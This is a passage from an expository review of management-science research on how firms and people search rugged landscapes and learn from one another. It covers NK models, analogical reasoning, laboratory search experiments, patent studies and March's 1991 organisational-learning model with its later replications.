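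The model has sixteen industries, one for each combination of four yes-or-no features, such as whether customers' tastes vary widely. Three of the features affect which choices perform well, and the fourth does not. A firm makes nine detailed choices, grouped into three policies. When the firm faces a new industry, its manager looks for a known industry that matches it on the features the manager considers important, and copies the three policies that worked best there. The manager then fills in the detailed choices at random and improves them by local search.

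The table shows how far these firms ended up ahead of firms that started with random policies, in percentage points of the best possible performance. In these runs, the policies interacted strongly with one another.

| Features the manager compares | Knows a tenth of the other industries | Knows half | Knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three that matter | 6.9 | 11.1 | 14.6 |
| One that matters | 6.5 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
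| The irrelevant one first, then two that matter | 5.5 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Only the irrelevant one | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

Wide experience helps mainly managers who know which features to compare. Managers who know only one or two industries gain little from comparing the right features, because they rarely have a good match to choose. The 14.6-point figure is generous, because a manager who knows all fifteen other industries and compares the right features always finds one that differs from the new industry only in the irrelevant feature, and so is an exact copy of it. Someone entering a novel business can't count on finding such a match.

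Even managers who looked only at the irrelevant feature seemed to benefit. One reason is that an industry picked this way still shares some relevant features with the new one by chance, and on average about a third of the nine choices contribute exactly the same in both industries. The other is that the baseline was weak, since all the firms in the table, including those with random policies, had to keep their initial policies permanently. When Gavetti and colleagues let firms change their policies, those with the best analogies had no reason to do so, while those with poor ones gained a lot. Firms that held on to a poor analogy typically did worse than local searchers who were free to change anything, so it is safer to start from an analogy than to stick to it.

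Analogies helped most when the policies depended on one another but the details within each policy did not. Choosing the right policies was then most of the problem, and local search could work out the details. When the details also interacted strongly, local search got stuck even in firms with the right policies.

Enron shows how a company can match the wrong features. After its apparent success in trading gas and electricity, its executives looked for other markets with fragmented demand, opaque prices and costly distribution networks, and chose broadband capacity, among others. But bandwidth did not suit the standard contracts that had made gas easy to trade, and the venture was a disaster. Gavetti and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked Stanford students how to respond to an imaginary foreign crisis. One group read a version with details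 that hinted at the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and the other read a version that hinted at Vietnam, with refugees fleeing in small boats. The first group was more likely to recommend force. Yet both groups gave the same answers when asked how similar the crisis was to each war, so they seemed unaware of what had swayed them.

### Changing what counts as good

A manager's beliefs also include a view of what makes a product succeed. In Csaszar and Levinthal's model, a firm's choices determine how it scores on several criteria, such as a car's safety and speed, and profit is a weighted sum of the scores. The manager considers only some of the criteria. Each period, the manager either tries changing one choice and judges the result by the current criteria, or tries replacing one criterion with another. The manager does all this before the product launches, and the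 firm learns its actual profit only at launch.

A firm can escape a local peak by changing the criteria it uses to judge alternatives. If the furniture maker judges its sofas by price and durability, it may reject a sofa that comes in parts because the joints are slightly weaker. If it judges them by price and ease of delivery, the same sofa may look like an improvement. To an outsider, the firm seems to have made a long jump, although its owner replaced only one criterion.

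New criteria help only if the firm has time to redesign the product around them. A manager who decides just before the launch that buyers want speed, not safety, is likely to end up with a car that is neither fast nor safe. In a typical set of runs, managers who put 90% of their effort into choices did better for about the first 30 periods than those who split their effort equally between choices and criteria. After that, the equal split did better. Managers who worked only on their criteria did worst, because they never changed the product.

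Considering more criteria did not always help either. Suppose there are nine criteria, each half as important as the one before. The first four carry 94% of the weight, and the other five mostly add small local peaks where the search can get stuck. If all nine matter equally, four carry only 44% of the weight, and a manager who ignores the rest will often misjudge a design. In the simulations, leaving some criteria out worked better when each carried less than about 70% of the weight of the one before.

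This gives some support to the simple frameworks that business schools teach, as long as they include the criteria that matter most. There are 190 ways to pick two of twenty possible criteria for a two-by-two chart. A shared framework also does not guarantee shared beliefs. Foss, Mazzelli and Weber note in *Behavioral Strategy* that managers may interpret an industry differently even if they all analyse it with Michael Porter's Five Forces, a standard checklist of competitive pressures.

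### Seeing too few connections or too many

Managers can also be wrong about which things affect one another. Martignoni, Menon and Siggelkow (2016), in *Consequences of misspecified mental models*, call a manager's beliefs underspecified if they leave out a real interaction and overspecified if they include one that doesn't exist. In one of their examples, a manager can promote a new product with flyers or television advertising, and may or may not think the weather matters.

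Suppose flyers bring in 100 orders on a sunny day and 40 on a rainy one, while television brings in 75 in any weather. If half the days are sunny, flyers average 70. A manager who ignores the weather will always choose television and get 75 orders a day, but using flyers on sunny days and television on rainy ones would raise the average to 87.5. More data won't correct the mistake as long as the manager keeps only one average for flyers.

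Now suppose the weather makes no difference, but the manager thinks it does. The manager keeps separate records for sunny and rainy days, so needs about twice as many trials to judge flyers equally well. But the false belief has one advantage. After an unlucky rainy day, the manager may give up flyers in the rain but still try them in the sun, whereas a manager who saw no connection might give them up altogether, as head office did with the risky division.

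Martignoni and colleagues trace their findings to a feedback loop. A manager's beliefs about interactions affect what the manager learns from results, which affects what the manager tries next and what can be learned from it. They found that overlooking real interactions and imagining false ones have opposite effects on exploration, and therefore on performance. These effects reversed when the second variable in the interaction was one the manager controlled, like staffing in a call centre, instead of one outside the manager's control, like the weather. So there is no general answer to whether managers should err towards simple or complicated beliefs.

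Whether beliefs become more complex or simpler as they develop may matter more. In *The Power of Open-Minded Simplicity in Mental Models*, Albert, Martignoni and colleagues found that simulated decision-makers tended to do better if they started with a simple model and refined it than if they started with a complex one and simplified it. People do seem to favour simple models. In *On the complexity of forming mental models*, Kendall and Oprea (2024) showed people sets of data and asked them to predict what would come next. Many failed to find any pattern that worked, and many who succeeded couldn't explain how. When several models fitted the data, people tended to choose the same simple ones. These were individuals solving abstract puzzles, but if managers share the tendency, rival firms may overlook the same opportunities. In that case, simulations that give each firm a different random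 starting point will exaggerate how varied firms are.

### Can anyone list the alternatives?

All these models assume that the modeller knows every choice, criterion and interaction, even if the manager does not. In 2014 Teppo Felin, Stuart Kauffman, Roger Koppl and Giuseppe Longo argued that this assumption is wrong for new business opportunities. Kauffman had himself introduced the NK model in biology.

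Kauffman has often illustrated the point with a screwdriver. People can use it to turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Its uses depend on what else is around and what somebody wants to do, so there is no complete list of them and no procedure for generating one. The same is true of a firm's buildings, skills and products. If nobody can list the alternatives, nobody can specify the landscape that contains them or give each one a probability. On this view, Simon's chess player is a misleading model for an entrepreneur, because the rules of chess determine which moves are possible, while an entrepreneur has no such rules and could not get them from more computing power.

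Farjoun (2008), in *Strategy making, novelty and analogical reasoning*, raised a related objection to the analogy model. He argued that analogy is not necessarily superior if one describes the strategist's situation differently, since managers may invent a strategy as well as find one. Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin (2008), in *Response to Farjoun's 'Strategy making, novelty, and analogical reasoning'*, summarised this part of his critique as a call for "a constructionist logic".

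Modellers who use landscapes can answer that they don't need a list of alternatives. Choices in the NK model have no specified content, so "choice 7" may be a use of a screwdriver that nobody has thought of, and the results about local peaks still hold. Csaszar and Levinthal accept that a strategist could attend to "an arbitrarily large number of dimensions". They describe strategy as the search for a small, simplified world that is still useful for predicting results in the real one. Modellers can also let firms alter the landscape, as Gavetti, Constance Helfat and Luigi Marengo did in 2017.

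This is a good defence of landscapes as a way to study how firms combine choices they have already thought of, but it doesn't explain how firms think of them. If the furniture maker discovers a fourth choice, such as renting out furniture, a modeller can expand the landscape from eight configurations to sixteen, but only by deciding when the new choice appears and drawing its payoffs at random. Felin and his co-authors leave the same gap. They argue that nobody can list the alternatives in advance, but they don't explain which firm will come up with a new one, or when.

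Researchers could partly test how much the objection matters in practice by asking people in an industry to list every change a group of firms might make in the next two years, sealing the lists, and later comparing them with what the firms did. If nearly all the changes the firms made were on the lists, a fixed landscape would be a reasonable approximation for that industry.

### Managers with theories

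Felin and Todd Zenger have proposed that new alternatives come from theories. In their theory-based view of strategy, an entrepreneur starts with a belief about how to create value. Others don't share this belief, and existing data may not support it. The entrepreneur then works out which problems stand in the way and looks for evidence and solutions that nobody else has a reason to seek.

Suppose the furniture maker's owner believes that many people put off buying a sofa because they can't get one up their stairs. From this belief she can come up with a product that was not among her three choices, a sofa in parts. She also knows what to check first. If she calls forty people who left the shop without buying and only two mention stairs, she can drop the idea before building anything. If twenty do, but a trial batch still sells badly, she knows to look at the price or the design instead of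 the need. A hill climber that tried the same sofa would learn only that performance had fallen.

In a trial published in 2020, Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues tested whether people can learn to work this way. They randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups and gave both a course on the same business subjects, but taught only one group to state a theory of why their idea should work, derive hypotheses from it and test these rigorously. That group later earned more revenue and was more likely to switch to a different idea, but no more likely to give up.

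A larger study in 2024 combined four trials with 759 firms. This time the trained entrepreneurs were more likely to abandon their ideas. They also tended to make a few major changes of direction, whereas the others more often made none or kept changing. The later result on abandonment is more reliable because the sample was larger, and it makes sense if many of the ideas were bad. But the entrepreneurs learned both to form theories and to test them carefully, so the difference may be due more to better testing than to the theories. The trials also started with people who already had an idea, so they provide little evidence on where first ideas come from.

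The theory-based view conflicts with some of the Carnegie school's models, but it is compatible with bounded rationality. The sofa maker doesn't wait for poor results before she looks for something new, as in problemistic search, and she doesn't restrict herself to small changes. But she has to act without knowing which option is best, so she is boundedly rational. In Puranam and colleagues' terms, her theory is part of her representation, and testing it is a process of transformation. Supporters of the theory-based view often present it as an alternative to bounded rationality, which they associate with searching a given space and reacting to feedback. But Camuffo and his colleagues themselves explain the results of the larger study partly as more efficient search for viable ideas.

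## Do real people and firms search as the models assume?

Researchers can check a model's search rule by giving people a similar problem and recording what they try. Jerome Busemeyer and his co-authors did this in two studies published in 1986 and 1987. Participants repeatedly divided a fixed amount of resources among several uses, as a professor divides working hours between research and teaching. They saw how well each division did. The return on one use could depend on how much went to the others.

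According to Puranam and colleagues, both studies found strong evidence of hill climbing. When a change improved the result, people tended to go further in the same direction, and when it made the result worse, they tried a different direction.

Busemeyer's participants could learn from a successful change what to try next, but a firm in the NK model can't. A professor who does better after moving two hours from teaching to research can move another two. A furniture maker that does better after it starts selling online has no second step of that kind to take, and it can't tell from its success which of its other choices to change next.

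### Selling pictures to a space traveller

Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, gave people an NK problem. Participants designed a product by combining attributes that interacted in ways they couldn't see, and learned how well each design performed after trying it. They searched close to their current design after a success and gradually farther away after failures. More interaction between attributes affected how far people searched only by changing how often they succeeded. People also stopped looking for small improvements too early.

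Benincasa's *Evolutionary Behavioral Economics* (2020) describes a similar experiment with 72 students at the University of Trento. They made pictures by switching ten abstract symbols on or off, and sold each one to a space traveller whose tastes they didn't know. Each student could make only 10 or 20 of the 1,024 possible pictures, depending on the group. Everyone did the task twice, once on a smooth landscape (K = 0) with one peak and once on a rugged landscape (K = 5) with 32 peaks. The screen showed all the student's earlier pictures and their prices.

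The table shows how many symbols students changed, compared with their best picture so far, when they tried something other than that picture.

| Symbols changed | Students with 10 trials | Students with 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 18.2% |
| 3 to 8 | 38.1% | 29.0% |
| 9 or 10 | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The students changed exactly one symbol in fewer than half of their attempts. Someone picking pictures at random would do so about 1% of the time, so the students clearly favoured local search, but less consistently than the standard hill climber, which changes one choice every time.

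After finding a new best picture, students changed about a third fewer symbols in the next one than after a failure. Part of this difference may arise because both experiments measured distance by counting changes from the best design so far. Suppose a student always changes one symbol of the latest picture. After a success, the next picture differs from the best one by one symbol, but after a failure it usually differs by two, the failed change and the new one. The student would seem to search farther after failing, despite following the same rule throughout. Researchers could check for this effect by also comparing each picture with the one just before it.

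There is also some doubt about whether search widens gradually. Benincasa's students searched farther after longer runs of failures, but the relationship disappeared in an analysis that controlled for how far they had searched in the previous trial.

On average, students changed 2.6 symbols on the smooth landscape and 2.5 on the rugged one, a difference that could be chance. This supports the common practice of giving simulated firms the same search rule at every level of K. The students needed different rules for the two landscapes, but nobody had told them which one they were on.

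### Did they explore too much?

Every student started from the worst picture. On the smooth landscape, this picture has the worse setting for all ten symbols, so a student who switched one more symbol on each trial would have earned a higher price every time and reached the best picture on the tenth. Only 57% of the students on the smooth landscape reached the best picture, although half of them had 20 trials, and nobody reached it on the rugged landscape.

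Large changes were a good idea at first, since switching five symbols at once would have taken a student about halfway to the best price on the smooth landscape in a single trial. Later, students did better to keep trying small changes. If two of the ten possible single changes would improve a picture, a student who tries four of the ten at random has a one-in-three chance of missing both, so four failures are poor evidence that no small change would help.

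The prizes may have encouraged some of the long shots. Only the best three of the 18 students in each session won anything beyond their €5 fee, so those who had fallen behind had little to lose by taking a big risk. Benincasa cites research in which such tournaments did not make people take more risks than payment by results did, but the Trento experiment had no group paid by results for comparison.

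The students also had to decide whether to search at all, and in 27% of their choices they sold their best picture again instead. Earlier research had not examined how the decision to continue searching is related to the decision about where to search, so Billinger, Srikanth and colleagues (2021) studied both in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Exploration and exploitation in complex search tasks*. The standard hill climber never stops searching, so it decides only where to search.

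Students who sell the same picture again may be satisficing, but a maximiser would also do this towards the end of the session. With two trials left, a student can sell a better picture at most twice, and a failed attempt means giving up a good sale. Students with 20 trials repeated their best picture 32% of the time, compared with 18% for those with 10. To identify satisficers, an experimenter would have to look at people who stop searching while they still have plenty of time to profit from a discovery.

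### What makes a problem hard for people?

Modellers usually treat a problem as harder when K is higher relative to N. Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2020), in *Human search in a fitness landscape*, argue that this is a poor measure of difficulty for people, because difficulty also depends on which changes the searcher considers. They report that people in several experiments changed an average of about 2.5 choices at a time.

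The furniture maker's eight configurations show why this matters, because which starting point is harder depends on how the firm searches. A firm that considers only single changes can get stuck at 100, where performance is 0.55. A firm that changes exactly two choices at a time can move from 100 to the best configuration, 111, where performance is 0.70. But if that firm starts at 000, it can never reach 111, because changing two choices always leaves it with an even number of yeses. It ends up at 011, where performance is 0.60.

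People may also notice which choices belong together. Vuculescu and her co-authors discuss a problem in which the choices come in pairs, and a pair works only if one choice is yes and the other no. Pairs of pairs have to be opposites in the same way. With eight choices, all four pairs work in 16 configurations, and changing any single choice spoils a pair. A one-change climber therefore gets stuck at any of the 16 it reaches, although only two are the best. Someone who has spotted the pairs can reverse a whole pair at once. Two of the researchers listed the moves people made while solving this problem and built a climbing program from them. The landscape was much smoother for this program than for the one-change climber.

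The moves they used came from an experiment that Vuculescu describes in *Searching far away from the lamp-post*. As the participants learned about the structure of the problem, they began to make moves based on what they had understood, as well as small changes and random jumps. An NK experiment can't reveal this ability, because the computer draws the contributions at random and leaves no pattern to discover, so people can only make small changes or jump blindly. Firms' problems probably lie between these two kinds. The furniture maker's owner can work out that a wide range suits online sales, but perhaps not how it will affect her suppliers.

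People also differ in how they search. *Microfoundations of Adaptive Search in Complex Tasks* (Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and Amidi, 2023) combined three laboratory studies in which 335 people solved a complex problem and took psychological tests. How long people persisted and how far they searched varied with their creativity, attention to detail and executive functions, the mental abilities used to plan and control attention. Most simulations give every searcher the same rule and let only their results differ. If the differences between people are large, two firms with identical results so far might search differently because they gave the job to different people.

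### When do people explore?

Puranam and colleagues report that people in bandit experiments tend to explore at first and to switch less between exploring and exploiting as they gain experience. They also report that the softmax rule is a good approximation of how people choose when they learn by trial and error.

The softmax rule produces the decline in switching even with a fixed exploration parameter, τ, so the decline alone doesn't show that people deliberately explore less over time. Suppose two options succeed 75% and 50% of the time, the learner initially rates both at 0.5, and τ is 0.1. The learner at first chooses each option half the time, but picks the worse one only 8% of the time once its estimates are correct. To find out whether τ also changes in people, researchers have to estimate it separately for early and late choices.

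As of 2015, researchers did not fully understand what makes people switch between exploring and exploiting. They knew that people differ considerably in their learning rates and in how much they explore, and psychologists had linked these differences to cognitive ability and a taste for novelty. There was also evidence that people rely more on simple reinforcement as a task demands more mental computation. If that holds for managers, the bandit model might describe an overloaded chief executive better than one with time to think.

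### Inventors and their patents

Laboratory experiments show how people search a landscape that the researcher has built, but in the field researchers have to infer the landscape. In 2001, Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson used patents to infer it for inventions. They looked at each patent's technology classes and at how readily earlier inventors had combined those classes with others. Suppose 100 earlier patents combined one class with 80 others, while 100 patents in another class combined it with only five. Fleming and Sorenson would treat the second class as more interdependent, because they reasoned that its components are hard to combine with anything new. They measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it.

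They found that inventions were less useful when their components were highly interdependent. The NK model predicts this if inventors search locally and get stuck on poor peaks. But inventors may also have combined a patent class with few others because few people were interested in it, in which case few later patents would cite inventions in that class either. Comparing patents within the same field reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since some parts of a field are more active than others. Patents also leave out most failed attempts, so we can learn little from them about how an inventor arrived at a design.

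In 2004 Fleming and Sorenson tested whether science helps inventors as a map helps the managers in Gavetti and Levinthal's model. They took a patent's references to scientific publications as a sign that its inventors had used science. According to Puranam and colleagues, they found that science was particularly valuable in fields with high interdependence, where local search soon gets stuck. For example, an inventor who knows why two materials react badly can rule out many designs without building them.

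Inventors who cite science may also work in better laboratories, which could be why their patents are useful. That would explain a general advantage for science, but it would explain why the advantage is greater where components interact only if better laboratories also concentrated on problems of that kind or were especially good at them. This is possible, since hard problems attract strong teams, but the result is still more informative than a simple link between science and citations would be.

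Researchers who study patents disagree about whether inventors search locally. According to Vuculescu and her co-authors, Fleming and Sorenson concluded that inventors rely less on local search and more on intelligent recombination, while Martin Ganco found in 2017 that an NK model with local search is a useful model of innovation. A patent shows only the finished combination, so if it differs from an earlier patent in four components, we can't tell from the patent whether the inventor changed them one at a time or all at once.

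### Interdependence and profits

In 2006 Michael Lenox, Scott Rockart and Arie Lewin added competition between firms to the NK model, and in 2010 they tested the resulting model with survey data. They found that average profits were highest at moderate levels of interdependence. At high levels, profits were especially unequal, with a few firms earning far more than the rest.

The two can makers from the Cyert-March market show how competition magnifies differences in search. If both find a method that costs $40 a case, each makes 20,000 cases and earns $400,000. If one instead gets stuck on a local peak with costs of $55 a case, then at the non-cooperative equilibrium the better firm makes 25,000 cases and earns $625,000, while the other makes 10,000 and earns $100,000. Few firms would get stuck like this if each firm's choices were independent of one another.

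The higher average at moderate interdependence also fits Chanda's simulated climbers, who did best when K was 2 or 4.

Still, industries differ in many ways besides interdependence. An industry with strongly connected activities may also have expensive factories that keep newcomers out, and large factories can make profits unequal even if every manager knows the best method. Profit might also affect interdependence, since a rich firm can afford to connect its design, production and sales more closely. A more convincing test would follow firms through a change in interdependence. For example, when manufacturers adopt a standard connector between two parts, they can redesign each part separately, so their profits should become more equal.

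### Plausible assumptions, few tests of predictions

In 2015, Puranam and colleagues reviewed the evidence for four assumptions about behaviour: people sometimes explore, they repeat what has worked, they look for improvements near what they already do (hill climbing), and they search when results are poor. They judged the assumptions plausible, with "cautious optimism". Laboratory experiments had shown hill climbing by individuals, and studies of firms' aspiration levels had supported the assumption that organisations search after poor results. The reviewers wanted stronger evidence that whole organisations climb hills and that individuals search after poor results. They also found that researchers had rarely tested the predictions that models derive from these assumptions.

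Experiments may show that people usually make small changes, but the prediction that firms will end up with lasting differences also requires their problems to have several peaks. If the firms are alike, they may have searched more widely than the model assumes or faced a smoother landscape. Puranam and colleagues think a field test mainly checks the assumed environment, because the assumptions about behaviour already have evidence to support them. That puts rather a lot of trust in the behavioural evidence, most of which comes from individuals doing small tasks.

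Research since 2015 has changed our understanding of how individuals search more than of how firms do. The results from the Trento students support the idea that people search near their best design after success, although the size of the effect is uncertain because of how distance was measured. They also suggest that a simulated manager who only climbs by changing one thing at a time is too simple. A more realistic one would mix small and large changes, respond to results, sometimes stop, and use any patterns it had learned to recognise in the problem. Whether modellers need all of this depends on their question. If managers occasionally change three things at once, several peaks can still keep firms different, but estimates of how often firms get stuck may no longer hold.

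There is still little direct evidence on how whole firms move across a landscape, and the patent studies disagree. The newer experiments don't test most of the predictions about firms either. The 2015 complaint about predictions therefore still largely applies.

### What can students show about firms in an hour?

Puranam and colleagues argue that a few people in a laboratory can count as an organisation, though readers of such experiments often object that they do not. They say that the leading definitions of an organisation require more than one member and goals that depend on the members' combined efforts, but set no minimum size beyond that. They think only convention explains calling a three-person firm an organisation but not a four-person team. They accept that a large firm may work differently from a small one, and that a member which is itself an organisation may behave differently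 from a person. They think researchers can start with small groups and then find out what changes.

This is a fair answer about size, but most of the experiments described here involved people working alone. When Billinger and other researchers gave the same NK task to individuals and to pairs, the pairs searched less locally and performed better, so even one colleague can change the behaviour that modellers want to describe.

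Supervision can also change how people search. In *Managing exploration in organizations*, Richter, Janjic and colleagues (2023) ran four laboratory studies with 444 participants. Some participants received regular feedback from a superior and had to explain their actions. The feedback contained no new information about the problem, yet they searched longer and farther than people without it. Feedback from peers or subordinates had no such effect, and neither did a request for explanations on its own. The researchers think that people under supervision try to look hard-working when their boss can't tell what a good result would be. A firm might therefore explore more than its managers would if each worked alone, for reasons unrelated to its aspiration level.

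Students also lack the knowledge that managers bring to their work. Benincasa used abstract symbols so that nobody could rely on experience. This makes it easier to see how people respond to results, but it removes the beliefs about cause and effect that guide a manager's first attempt. *Cognitive microfoundations of search*, by Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and Amidi, describes a 2018 study in which physicists had such knowledge and based search algorithms on their theories. Members of the public used a game-like program to help cool real atoms in a laboratory. They adapted their search to their results, as people do in the artificial tasks, but explored far more than the physicists' algorithms did.

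A student in the experiments can try a new picture in a minute and return to the old one in the next trial, but a furniture maker that closes its shops may wait a year for clear results and be unable to get the shops back. Managers facing such a decision might change fewer things at a time than students do, or study each change longer before making it. The experiments are therefore better evidence that results influence where people search than of how widely a firm will search.

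## What happens when members, and firms, learn from one another?

A new employee learns much about a firm's business from colleagues, manuals and training courses rather than by trial and error. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models an organisation whose members learn only in this way. The organisation has a "code", which represents its rules, procedures and accepted beliefs.

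### A handbook that learns

The model runs as follows.

1. The computer draws a reality of 30 facts, each equally likely to be true or false.
2. Each of 50 members starts with a random view on every fact: true, false or no opinion. The handbook starts with no opinions.
3. In each period, members compare their views with the handbook. Wherever it has an opinion that differs from theirs, they adopt it with probability p₁.
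4. At the same time, the handbook learns from the members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who don't.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the members and the handbook agree on everything.

If p₂ is 0.5 and five of the better-informed members disagree with the handbook while three agree, then k is 2 and the handbook changes with probability 0.75.

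Nobody in the model checks a belief against reality, yet the organisation's handbook ends up more accurate than any member was at the start. The average member begins by being right about 10 of the 30 facts, and the best of the fifty is typically right about 16. Chanda, Ray and McKelvey (2018) reran the model 10,000 times in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, and the handbook was right about more than 70% of the facts on average, or over 21 of the 30. It can become more accurate than the best member because different members are right about different facts. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, considers this one of the most important and least emphasised insights of March's paper.

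March's model assumes that the firm can tell who knows more. Rodan extended the original program and found that the firm learned better when it chose whom to listen to by performance instead of seniority. Recent performance was a better guide than a long record, especially when the environment was changing fast.

### Why slow learners help

March tried learning rates between 0.1 and 0.9. The organisation ended up with the most knowledge when the handbook was updated quickly from the members' beliefs and the members learned slowly from the handbook. Members who learn fast adopt the handbook's mistakes before their own beliefs can be used to correct them.

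*Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (Jo, 2024) reduces the model to a single fact, which makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the handbook is wrong and only one member knows the truth. In each period, the firm corrects the handbook to match this member's belief with probability q, and the member adopts the handbook's mistake with probability p. If the correction happens first, or in the same period, everyone eventually learns the truth. If the member adopts the mistake first, nobody is left who knows the truth. Everyone therefore ends up knowing the truth with probability q/(p + q − pq).

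| Member's learning rate (p) | Truth wins if q = 0.5 | Truth wins if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 53% | 91% |

If the handbook is right from the start, slow learning only delays the moment when everyone agrees with it.

In Jo's version, updating the handbook faster is always better. In March's, when members learned fast, the organisation ended up knowing more if the handbook was updated slowly. This is probably because Jo's version has only one fact, so anyone who knows more than the handbook must be right about it. March's has 30, and the better-informed members are still wrong about many of them. Updating the handbook quickly copies their errors into it, and other members then learn those errors.

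March also found that a mix of fast and slow learners does better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Suppose two members know the truth and q is 0.5. If both learn at a rate of 0.5, the truth has a 76% chance of prevailing under Jo's formula for two members. If one learns at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the chance is 91%, because the slow learner will probably keep the true belief until the handbook adopts it.

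But the slow learners get little of the benefit. Until everyone agrees, the fast learners know more, because they quickly pick up what their slower colleagues have contributed to the handbook. March pointed out that members therefore have no obvious reason to learn slowly, even though the organisation needs some who do.

### Why some turnover helps

Newcomers can also supply variety. March gave every member the same chance of leaving in each period and replaced those who left with recruits who held random beliefs. After 20 periods, moderate turnover had improved the handbook if members learned fast, but any turnover made it worse if they learned slowly. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they were useful because a few of them were right where the handbook and all the old-timers were wrong.

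Turnover matters more when reality changes. In one set of runs, each fact had a 2% chance of reversing each period. Without turnover, the handbook improved for a while and then declined until it was no more accurate than guessing, because once all members agreed with the handbook, they had nothing left to learn from it, even as the facts kept changing. With 10% turnover, the handbook stayed moderately accurate.

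Jo calculated the best rate of turnover for an organisation with one member and one fact. If p and q are both 0.5 and the fact has a 1% chance of reversing in each period, the best rate is 14%, and the member is then right 75% of the time. Without turnover, the member would be right only half the time in the long run. If the fact has a 5% chance of reversing, the best rate rises to 26%, but the member is right only 61% of the time.

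### Repairs to the model

March did not publish his program. In *Replicating agent-based models*, Chanda and Miller (2019) rebuilt the model from his description, but their graphs did not match his (Chanda, 2021, *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*). They then obtained the original program from March and found three features that his article either didn't mention or contradicted. Removing these features made March's main findings stronger.

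Other researchers have shown that the findings depend on March's choice of settings. Mitomi and Takahashi (2015), in *A Missing Piece of Mutual Learning Model of March (1991)*, tested the two ends of the range of learning rates, which he had left out. They found that extremely slow learning is harmful too, so the best rate lies between the extremes. If members never learn from the handbook, their knowledge never improves, and the handbook stops improving once it is more accurate than every member.

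In March's model, members start out right about a third of the facts, wrong about a third and undecided about the rest. Chanda and colleagues replaced 15% of each member's starting beliefs with wrong ones, so the members began with about 28% right and 43% wrong. The majority's errors entered the handbook, which was wrong about 84% of the facts after two periods. It finished with less than 40% right, and did better when most members learned fast, because slow learners spent longer exposed to a bad handbook and lost more of what they had known. The advantage switched from slow to fast learners when about 10% of the beliefs had been replaced.

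March's case for slow learning is therefore weaker for a firm entering a business that most of its staff misunderstand. Such a firm has plenty of variety, but can't make good use of it in its handbook.

### Keeping groups partly apart

In a 2010 model, Christina Fang, Jeho Lee and Melissa Schilling removed the handbook and let members learn directly from one another in groups. According to Chanda and colleagues, the organisation performed best with a moderate number of links between the groups.

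Suppose the furniture company has five workshops of ten people, and only one workshop has found a good way to join a frame. If everyone learns from everyone, the ten people who use that method are outnumbered four to one and may give it up. If the workshops have no contact, the other forty people never hear of it. With a few links between workshops, the ten can keep their method long enough for the others to notice how well it works. David Lazer and Allan Friedman had found a similar trade-off in 2007, using an NK model. On complex problems, networks that spread information efficiently did better at first but worse in the long run.

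Separate groups may matter less where a firm has a good organizational code, meaning a shared store of knowledge like a handbook. In *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006) let members learn from both the code and one another. Chanda and colleagues report that contact with distant colleagues became redundant when the code already carried knowledge between them.

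### When a colleague's mistake looks like your own

In March's model, members can copy one another's beliefs, but what one member does has no effect on another's results. In coupled learning, each person's results depend partly on what the others do, so one person may fail because of what someone else did.

Suppose the furniture company sells a sofa in parts, and its designer and packer work at separate sites. The sofa arrives undamaged only if the designer uses bolts instead of glue and the packer uses flat boxes instead of crates. Each week, the designer and the packer each choose whichever of their own two options they rate higher. They then learn only whether the deliveries succeeded (1) or failed (0), and each moves the rating of their chosen option halfway towards that result.

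After some good weeks, the designer rates bolts at 0.8 and glue at 0.5. Then the packer tries crates and the sofas break. The designer's rating for bolts falls to 0.4, so she switches to glue, although bolts were the right choice. When the packer returns to flat boxes the next week, the sofas break again, this time because of the glue. If the designer moved her rating only a tenth of the way towards each result, it would fall to 0.72 and she would keep using bolts. Puranam and colleagues credit Lounamaa and March (1987) with pointing out, in an early model, the danger of learning fast when colleagues are adjusting to one another.

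The pair can also struggle to find the right combination in the first place. If they start with no opinion, rating every option at 0.5 and choosing at random between equal ratings, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them is right in the first week.

| Week | Designer | Packer | Result | Ratings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bolts | crates | failure | bolts 0.25, glue 0.5; crates 0.25, flat boxes 0.5 |
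| 2 | glue | flat boxes | failure | all 0.25 |

Both have now made the right choice once, abandoned it, and gone back to guessing. On average, they need 3.5 weeks to reach their first success.

If both members start out mildly wrong, rating glue and crates at 0.6 and the better options at 0.5, they do better, because they fail together in the first week, then switch together and succeed in the second. Puranam and Murali Swamy found a similar effect in a coupled bandit model, where two members who began with incorrect beliefs could do better than members who began with no preference between the options. The advantage grew when members learned faster. It shrank when they communicated better, because they could then recognise a failure that was not their own.

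However, wrong beliefs help in the sofa example only because both people are ready to change at the same time. If the packer rates crates at 0.9 and flat boxes at 0.3, he sticks with crates for a week after the designer gives up glue. From then on they alternate between bolts with crates and glue with flat boxes, and never succeed unless one of them experiments.

They would switch together if the packer took his ratings from the designer, but agreement can also end the search too soon. Suppose glue with crates gives a result of 0.5 instead of 0. Two people who both rate these options at 0.6 and the alternatives at 0.5 will then lower their ratings towards 0.5 but never below it, so they will never try bolts with flat boxes. *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation* (Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam, 2022) treats finding good actions and coordinating them as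 a joint problem, in which it matters who influences whom. Thorbjørn Knudsen and Kannan Srikanth had described the same tension in 2014, where aligning members' beliefs reduces confusion between them but also restricts what they explore.

### Copying another firm

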